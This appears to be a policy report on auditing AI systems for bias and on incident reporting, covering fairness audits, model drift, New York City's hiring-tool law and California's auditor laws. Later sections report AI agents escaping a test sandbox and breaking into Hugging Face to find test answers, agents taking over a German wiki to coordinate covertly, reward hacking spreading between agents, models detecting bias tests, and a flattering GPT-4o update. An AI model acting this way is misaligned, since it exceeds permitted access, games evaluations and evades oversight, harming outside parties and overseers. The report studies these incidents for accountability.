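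The auditor also needs the right answer and the person's group for every text, which she would rarely have for job applicants. She has to retrain her imitations repeatedly, which takes a lot of computing. The method would suit an auditor whose queries are expensive or strictly limited, but it might not save a charity much money overall.

### Pooling results

A single auditor may not have enough realistic cases to test a model. Hospitals and employers have them, but can't freely share patient records or job applications. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each organisation query the model with its own cases and share only four counts: how many cases it tested from each of two groups, and how many in each group got a positive decision.

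The organisations add up the counts instead of averaging their separate gaps, which can change the result. Suppose one employer tests 90 women and 10 men and the model selects half of each, while another tests 10 women and 90 men and the model selects a tenth of each. Neither employer finds a gap, but across both employers the model selects 46 of 100 women and 14 of 100 men, a gap of 32 points. Biswas and colleagues want the combined figure because a single auditor with all the cases would get the same one. The combined figure is correct for selection rates across the whole population, but misleading if the question is whether either employer treats women and men differently.

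Auditors can also lie easily when they share only counts. In one experiment, a model flagged 20.8% of comments mentioning Christians as toxic and 43.6% of those mentioning Muslims. Biswas and colleagues counted a model as fair if the two rates differed by no more than 5 percentage points. When 20 honest auditors shared their counts once, two dishonest auditors could make this model look fair by inventing their own counts.

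One defence against dishonest auditors is to divide the audit into rounds and compare each auditor's new counts with that auditor's own earlier ones. An honest auditor's results should stay fairly steady because she draws from the same collection of cases every time, while someone trying to cancel out the honest results has to keep changing his. If the new counts differ from the old by S standard deviations, they get a weight of 1/(1 + S)², so a difference of three standard deviations reduces the weight to 1/16. An honest auditor with unusual results keeps most of her influence because nobody compares her with the majority.

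Biswas and colleagues tested this with 20 honest auditors and 1 to 19 dishonest ones, using Llama-3.1-8B to predict professions from biographies. Without a defence, the dishonest auditors made an unfair model pass in 97% of audits. Taking the median of the auditors' selection rates reduced that to 24%, and the new method to 3%. Even when 19 of the 39 auditors were dishonest, the new method never passed the models with gaps of 27 and 15 points, but it passed a model with a gap of 6 points, just over the limit, in 20% of audits.

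These results generously assume that the dishonest auditors don't coordinate, that the provider can't recognise audit queries, and that the honest auditors' cases together represent everyone the model serves. An obvious way around the defence is also to tell the same lie in every round. Biswas and colleagues reply that such an attacker could no longer adjust to the honest results. But the attacker might not need to if they already knew roughly how large the gap was, and the attackers in the main experiments always adjusted.

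### Testing from the inside

All of these methods change or select the text that goes into the model. With white-box access, an auditor can instead change how the model represents a person. A model's internal activity at any layer is a long list of numbers, and a concept like gender often corresponds roughly to a direction in which those numbers move. An auditor can find this direction simply by averaging the activity for many texts about women, doing the same for texts about men, and subtracting one average from the other. The result is called a steering vector.

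Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used a refined version of this to test for bias. One of their examples is a bank that wants gender to have no effect on its credit decisions:

1. The auditor establishes how the bank uses the model, which here rates applicants as good or bad risks.
2. She sets the requirement that gender must not affect the rating.
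3. She turns applicants' details into written profiles with no stated gender.
4. She finds the model's gender direction, using separate texts that need have nothing to do with loans.
5. She removes any remaining gender signal from each profile's internal representation, then adds the signal back in steps from fully masculine to fully feminine, recording the rating each time.
6. She fits a straight line to the ratings. If its slope is close enough to zero, the model meets the requirement.

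Cyberey and colleagues compared this internal test with ordinary black-box tests on credit scoring, court verdicts, university admissions and medical questions. On 1,000 German credit profiles, changing the stated gender shifted Llama-3.1-8B's average probability of a "bad" rating by only 0.7 percentage points. The internal test gave a slope of 5.1 points, with men rated as riskier. The contrast is large, although a slope and a difference between groups aren't quite the same measure.

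To check whether the internal test had found a real bias, Cyberey and colleagues replaced the stated gender in the profiles with first names. With names that only men or only women have, the gap was 4.3 points, close to the internal result. It fell to 1.3 points when they included names for which up to a tenth of the people are of the other sex. The bias therefore seems real, but the ordinary test may be closer to what most applicants would experience.

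The internal test usually found little bias in admissions and medicine, as did the black-box tests, so it doesn't find bias everywhere. The test also barely changed how much the credit ratings depended on other facts, such as credit history.

The internal test's measurements can vary a lot, however. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, the test gave a slope of 19.7 points towards convicting Black defendants with one steering vector and 4.6 points with another made from different texts. The black-box tests were even less consistent, since they disagreed about which race the model favoured. A regulator could use the internal test to decide where to look more closely, but could hardly base a fine on it when the choice of texts can change the result fourfold. The method also relies on the assumption that a single direction can represent gender or race, and Cyberey and colleagues tested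 it only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Karvonen and Marks used the same idea to reduce bias. They found the directions for race and gender, then set every candidate's position along each to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose CVs with white names average 4 on the race direction and those with Black names average −2. The midpoint is 1, so the software changes every candidate's value to 1 and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged.

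The change reduced the gaps in four open models to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1. It also worked when membership of a university's alumni group, instead of a name, indicated race, although Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using other material. Mistral Small's score on a general knowledge test fell by only 0.1 points, but the smaller Gemma-3 12B's fell by 3.7. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan removed only about half the bias from two smaller models and worked poorly when the prompt changed, so the method may not transfer easily. The method also wouldn't remove a penalty for career breaks. An employer without access to the parameters would have to ask the provider to make the change.

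### Reporting the result

Casper and colleagues argue that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing the auditor's access and methods. A clean result from three days of black-box queries is much weaker evidence than one from a month with the parameters and training records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of leading AI companies. For a CV-screening product, the audit report should also give the model version, system prompt, temperature, source of the test CVs and number of comparisons.

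Who sees an audit report depends on which layer was audited. Mökander and colleagues expect the full governance report to go to the provider's management and usually stay private, though law enforcers and companies that build on the model would receive selected evidence. They want at least a summary of every application audit to be public.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend reporting a range instead of only a pass or a fail, and finding a violation only if the whole range is above the legal limit. In the earlier example, the range was −2.4 to 6.4 points and the limit was 5, so an auditor would report that 1,000 applicants per group were too few to decide.

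## Can the result of an audit be relied on?

Suppose the CV-screening product passes its audit, and the employer files the report and keeps using the product for another year. The report is useful to a regulator only if the product behaved normally during the audit and still behaves the same way. The regulator also needs employers to commission audits and auditors to do them properly.

### How long a result stays true

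Most employers don't run a leading model on their own computers. Their software sends each request to the provider, along with the name of the model that should answer. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two ways the answers can change without the employer doing anything. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter or altering a default setting. In product drift, the provider retires the model or lets a different one answer under the old name.

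To measure the effect on audits, Facchini had language models act as a venture capital fund. Each model read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name varied to suggest a man or a woman and one of six origins. The founder had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, or a less prestigious university in the same country, such as the University of Utah. Each model assessed each of the 216 combinations 25 times. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 on models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic, sending 248,400 requests in total.

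Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs with the basic pitch, which was for an AI language-learning tool. In October 2026 Facchini also tested six models on six pitches from different industries. The premium for an elite university was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The size of the premium was less stable. Of the four models from 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. Its premium had fallen from about €17,000 to about €13,000. Relative to the spread of the amounts, it had fallen to roughly four fifths of its original size. An advantage for founders with French names also seemed to disappear. The prompts were exactly the same, so they can't have caused the change.

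The other three models from 2025 were no longer available. Mistral retired its model on 31 May 2026, Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash the next day, and Together AI had already withdrawn the DeepSeek model from the hosting service Facchini used. All four successors had a different pattern of bias from the model they replaced. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among the founders it funded, gave elite ones about €30,400 more. The new model's gap in funding decisions was 33 points, but its gap in amounts was only about €9,400. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk by about two-thirds.

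Facchini then read the public documents of the five providers and Together AI to see how much warning customers get.

| Company | Notice promised for generally available models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | Gave 3 months for GPT-4.1, which shuts down on 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | Gave 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Plans no retirement of Claude Fable 5.1 before September 2027 |
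| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Published only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None | Gave 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice they had promised, though OpenAI's policy allows less when safety or compliance requires it. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. Google also replaced a model without changing its name. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and since 8 October has sent requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google disclosed this in a list of changes on its website, but an auditor who saw only the model's answers would not have known. An audit done on the day of release would have applied to the model behind that name for only eight weeks.

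### What one experiment can show

The evidence that models are retired and replaced is strong, because the companies publish the dates, but the evidence for version drift is weaker. The nine effects that Facchini measured in GPT-4.1 together changed more than chance would easily explain. But the fall in the elite premium was not significant on its own in the stricter test, which accounted for the small number of founders' names and the number of comparisons. Facchini's software also didn't record which model had answered in 2025, so OpenAI might have swapped the model rather than changed how it ran.

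Repeating the test after five weeks helps to separate drift from noise. GPT-4.1's elite premium hardly moved in that time, which makes the change over the previous year more convincing. But Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose by about a quarter. Facchini repeated each model's test only once, so nobody can tell whether Claude changed or whether its results normally vary that much.

The experiment also concerns investment, and a preference for elite universities isn't discrimination under most laws. A fund might even be able to justify it. Regulators care more about sex bias. GPT-4.1 slightly favoured female founders, but this preference changed no more over the year than it did over five weeks, so an audit of the model for sex bias would have stayed roughly accurate. DeepSeek's new model, by contrast, favoured women almost three times as strongly as the old one.

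Other experiments suggest that replacing a model matters more than how long it stays in service. In the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's models differed in which sex they favoured. The evidence on models that keep their names is mixed. Facchini cites one comparison in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions very differently in June 2023 than in March. In another, GPT-3.5's answers to questions about 18 common biases in managers' decisions stayed largely the same.

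Facchini concludes that an audit provides evidence about only one model on one date, even though a whole class of models can share a bias. One proposed remedy is therefore to audit all of a provider's successive models for the same bias. This would have worked for the elite premium, which every model shared, but it would have worked badly for sex bias in hiring, which changed direction from one OpenAI model to another. Nobody knows in advance which biases will carry over to a new model, so an employer still has to test each one.

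### Repeating the audit after every change

Facchini's main proposal is to run a new audit when the model changes instead of at fixed intervals. An announcement that a model is about to be retired or redirected would trigger one. So would a change in the fingerprint, a code that some providers attach to an answer to identify the set-up that produced it. Providers would have to announce changes and state in every response which model version had answered. The employer would keep this information with the exact prompt, so that an auditor could later tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

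This would be an improvement on an annual audit, but how practical it is depends on the kind of audit. An employer could rerun a correspondence experiment automatically, and Facchini's took only 5,400 requests per model for each pitch. An audit based on real applicants has to wait until the new model has assessed enough of them, and by then the provider may have replaced it again. A sensible rule might require the automatic test after every model change and a full audit only when the results shift by more than a set amount.

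Even that rule would miss some version drift. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's answers. Customers don't get a date for each change, so an employer would also need occasional spot checks. It could avoid the problem by running a model with publicly available parameters on its own computers, where nothing changes without its consent, but it would then have to maintain the model itself and give up the strongest commercial models.

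Someone must also have the power to impose these duties. An employer in New York can't make a provider in California announce its changes, and Facchini reads the EU's AI Act as setting no notice period for changes to the model behind a high-risk system.

### Behaving well for the auditor

A provider that can put a different model behind a name for ordinary business reasons could also do so to deceive. It might send an auditor's requests to a better-behaved model than the one its customers get, and the auditor would still see the name she expected. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted to a similar deception, in which software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them.

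A model can also behave differently when it is being tested, even if nobody intended it to. For example, the models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested usually identified a set of identical CVs as a check for bias.

Passing can also become the aim in less deliberate ways. Facchini cites an experiment by Botelho and Wang in which GPT models avoided ranking women and minority founders last, but didn't make them any more likely to win. An audit that counted only last places would have passed these models. Auditors may also choose the data or model version that gives the best figures, a practice that *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) discusses as "discrimination-hacking".

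The version record that Facchini proposes is the easiest remedy, since it adds only a line to each response. It would reveal an honest replacement like Google's. But the provider writes the record, so it doesn't protect against a provider that lies. It may also miss version drift, since Claude Fable 5.1's results changed while the model name in its responses stayed the same.

Cryptography offers stronger evidence. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's parameters. In practice, no other set of parameters will match this code. The provider then sends each answer with a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the parameters, so the provider can keep them secret. An employer could demand the same proof for real applicants to confirm that the model assessing them is the one the auditor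 tested.

Producing such a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, so a provider would struggle to do it for every CV. It might have to limit the proofs to a random sample, which an outsider would choose after the answers had been given. Special chips that sign a statement of which software they ran would need less computing, but everyone would then have to trust the chips' maker and their security. The commitment would also have to include the system prompt and the filters, because changing either can change the decision. Even a valid proof shows only which model answered, so the audit result can still be misleading if the model detects tests and answers them differently.

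The best defence against a model detecting an audit is to use real cases, or test cases that it cannot distinguish from real ones. An auditor can compare the decisions that the product has already made about real applicants from different groups, since there was no audit to detect at the time. New York City's law on hiring tools relies mainly on this kind of evidence, which also has problems.

### New York City's compulsory audits

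New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

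The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that produce a score, the auditor counts how many applicants in each group scored above the median for the whole sample.

The median can be a poor guide to what happens to applicants. Suppose the CV-screening product scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The ratio for women is 48/52, or about 0.92. But the employer interviews only applicants who score 7 or more, and 20 men and 10 women do. The ratio for interviews is 0.5, and the audit doesn't have to report it.

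Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The required calculation leaves out age, so it would not help the 52-year-old bookkeeper. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that traces the law's narrow list of traits partly to industry lobbying. Cen and Alur point out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect.

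### How many employers complied?

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

These figures don't prove that the others broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision. One employer may therefore need an audit when another using the same software does not. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how it makes decisions. An employer may have published no audit because it doesn't use such a tool, because it decided that the law doesn't apply, or because it is ignoring the law. *Null Compliance* uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the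 employers that comply but not those that don't.

An employer also has a financial reason not to publish its audit results. The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while publishing a bad ratio could invite a discrimination lawsuit that costs much more. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied on complaints, but an applicant can hardly complain about a missing audit if she doesn't know that software scored her.

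Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 116 audits in 44 reports published up to early November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all such software. The researchers found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, even though the law requires an audit every year. Some employers had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address.

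### What the published audits show

Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Most individual ratios were higher, but many of them were based on incomplete data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these applicants far outnumbered those who had.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants gave no information. If all x belonged to that group, its true selection rate would lie between two extremes:

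s/(a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit that it selected them all. If a tool selected 40 of 100 women and half of the men, the audit would report an impact ratio of 0.8. But if the sex of another 50 applicants was unknown, the women's selection rate could be from 27% (40/150) to 60% (90/150). If the men's rate stays at 50%, the impact ratio lies between 0.53 and 1.2, so a regulator can learn very little from the reported 0.8.

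Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they divided these applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty in audits that some companies presented as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

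The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants, even if its cut-off is much stricter than the others'. Pooling can also hide differences between jobs, because a tool that disadvantages Black applicants for one role and favours them for another may look balanced overall. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools passed bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

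When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, as 16% of the reports did. Some of this data had no clear connection to the tool, and in at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Changes to the tools over time also make the results harder to interpret, because the audits usually gave no version number. When a ratio changed between 2023 and 2024, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell whether the tool had changed or only the applicants.

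### The city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the findings. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department's reviewers had not followed their own written procedure or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's information line, and 75% of them never reached the department.

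The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, asking companies to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could settle whether the law applies to an employer, which the students could not determine.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since increased the department's budget and staff, and that it has a new division for research and data analysis. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. His early priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions, and WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. But stronger enforcement would not change what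 the audits calculate. Even if every employer in the city complied perfectly, the audits would still leave out age and could still ignore the cut-off that decides who gets an interview.

### Who checks the auditors?

In New York, an auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or in the outcome of the audit. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who often fails clients may lose business. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that gave tools a "pass" on various standards, even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything. This doesn't prove favouritism, because employers may not publish failures, but readers of a pass can't tell which explanation is right.

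California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) summarises two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Senate Bill 813 sets the criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems and models. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out the audits the bill covers. The bill also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

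Neither law, as Xinhua and StateScoop describe them, requires a company to have its AI audited, but other laws do. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes another new Californian law, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. Illinois went further in July 2026, when it required the largest developers of advanced AI to undergo an outside audit every year.

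The Californian laws define an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This resembles a governance audit more than a test of how a product treats applicants. A registered auditor could confirm that the software firm has a procedure for detecting age bias without testing the firm's product on any CVs. It is also unclear whether someone who only calculates impact ratios for a client would need to register.

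Newsom argued that recent incidents showed the need for meaningful safeguards, and called on the federal government to set national rules. OpenAI supported both laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the laws. It objected that California was creating its own system of auditing and standards while national and international standards were still developing, which could subject companies to different rules in different places.

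The Alliance has a point about standards. New York shows the problem with requiring audits before anyone has settled how to do them, and a register can't make a bad calculation informative. But the objection is weaker against rules on independence, because an auditor with a stake in the result is a problem whatever the standard. California has also left more than two years to prepare the register, though until then anyone can offer these audits there.

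A company can also submit to outside scrutiny without such a law. On 20 October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims it didn't intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

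The review wasn't about hiring, but it was more informative than many of New York's audits. METR assessed the conclusion separately from the evidence for it, so a reader learns that the claim is probably true but poorly supported. An auditor who only checked whether Anthropic had followed its procedures could have missed that the procedures might not work. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Outsiders can't check that judgement because the examples remain private, and METR could make it only because Anthropic let it see them. California's two new laws would not stop a company with more to hide from refusing such access.

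## How do regulators learn of harm that nobody intended?

Auditors and providers can test only for harms that somebody has thought of. Some harms appear only when millions of people use a model, when one person talks to it for months, or when many copies of it work side by side. Regulators then depend on somebody noticing the harm and reporting it, and the provider is not always the first to notice.

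### Why testing before release misses some harms

Training a model to win users' approval can teach it to flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model was praising bad ideas and encouraging users' doubts and anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update had done well in the company's tests and in a trial with a small number of users. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and released the update anyway. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it largely measured the same approval the training rewarded.

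Other harms build up over long use. Testers mostly try short conversations, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in longer ones. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

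Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, can also go beyond the task they were given. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Without being told to, the models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

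The test itself was part of the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of the company's models had ever solved, and that the agents rarely gave up. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the intrusion. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The harm happened during testing, and the model mainly responsible was never meant for release.

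Testing one agent at a time also misses what agents pick up from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, which is evidence against the explanation that agents had concluded the rules allowed it. The cheating also carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. OpenAI noticed something similar in the Hugging Face case, where agents adopted goals from one another.

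Finally, some harm can't be detected by testing products one at a time. Suppose five employers use screening products that each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If the products make their mistakes independently, about 3 in 10,000 qualified applicants will be rejected by all five, because 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. If the products all make the same mistakes, that number rises to 2,000 in 10,000. An auditor who tests each product separately will find an error rate of 20% in both cases.

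Real models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance with three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so an industry can't rely on a variety of vendors to solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Neither paper measures how many applicants real employers have shut out this way.

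### Who must report an incident, and when?

Under the AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises them. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to report to national authorities, but it will have little effect until December 2027, when the postponed high-risk rules apply. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, requires reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

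| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 (most powerful models) | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice (signatories only) | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
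| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| SB 53, as enacted | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

California's trigger is much narrower than the European ones. A "critical safety incident" can be theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A hiring product that unfairly rejected thousands of women would meet none of these conditions.

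The European reporting triggers also have gaps. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki for about two months and used it to pass messages to one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has shown any measurable harm, so none of the deadlines clearly applied. OpenAI eventually sent the Commission a report, but a spokesperson would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company reported without undue delay.

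American law would have required even less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that US transparency laws so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". OpenAI has promised a voluntary framework for disclosing such incidents, but Johnston would prefer to expand the law.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act's reporting duty covers the Hugging Face intrusion. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably doesn't, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the duty applies to providers of models already on it. This argument is strong for the unreleased model that did most of the damage, but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, whose agents copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset.

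Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how providers should report incidents during testing, and compares the problem to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. The comparison is good because companies run their most demanding tests before release. But requiring providers to report everything unintended that an agent does would overwhelm the AI Office with trivial reports. It might be more workable to require a report when an agent leaves its test environment or uses an outsider's computers without permission, whether or not anyone can show damage.

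### "We learned of it from a corporate blog"

Hugging Face was the first to tell the public. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems and that it had informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI linked its own models to the intrusion on 20 July and said so in a blog post the next day.

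Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", The Next Web reports in *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. But on 31 July a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude models had hacked into three companies during tests, had both informed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

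Both accounts could be true. Benifei sits in the Parliament, which the companies may not have told, and OpenAI had only about a day between making the connection and publishing it. But if Küsters is right about the law, Benifei's complaint is still partly fair, since the Commission heard privately only because the companies chose to tell it.

The more serious delay was inside OpenAI. A team there saw models reaching the internet in late May, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI says the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant these events were. A duty to report near misses might have alerted the AI Office weeks before the intrusion, but only if staff had understood what they were seeing.

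Under-reporting is to be expected, mainly because a provider can't report harm it hasn't noticed. Outside researchers, for example, discovered the messages on the German wiki. A provider also has some reason not to look too hard, since a report can lead to an investigation and a fine. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because a company that monitors its agents closely may report more incidents than a careless one.

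### Complaints and whistleblowers

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes three channels through which people outside the provider can contact the Commission. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach that falls under the AI Office's exclusive authority. A company that builds products on a general-purpose model can complain if the model's provider has not met its duties, such as those on documentation or cybersecurity. People who work with AI providers can report breaches confidentially through a whistleblower tool.

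The second channel could be the most useful for problems like biased hiring. The software firm that built the product used to screen the fictional bookkeeper's CV can compare thousands of the model's answers, while she sees only a rejection letter. But the firm relies on the provider and may not want to antagonize it. If the bookkeeper complained about the employer, her complaint would normally go to a national authority, but by March 2026 only eight EU countries had told the Commission which office to contact.

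Employees often know about a danger before anyone is harmed. *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives, months before the Hugging Face intrusion, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to the passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

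SB 53 protects some employees who warn the authorities about a developer. They must be responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. SB 53 would probably not protect an engineer who reported that a model flattered users or gave older applicants lower scores, although other employment laws might.

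### Lawsuits, databases and the press

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over chat logs and internal emails, which makes it a good way to find out what happened. But it usually comes after the harm and takes years. Companies may also settle before the evidence becomes public.

Public databases are quicker but much less reliable. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents and summarises them with AI. It has at least three entries on the German wiki. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the takeover to May 2023, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts it in spring 2024. Both dates are wrong by at least two years. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the case with the Hugging Face intrusion.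 A regulator who counted entries to track trends would count this incident three times, including twice in the wrong year.

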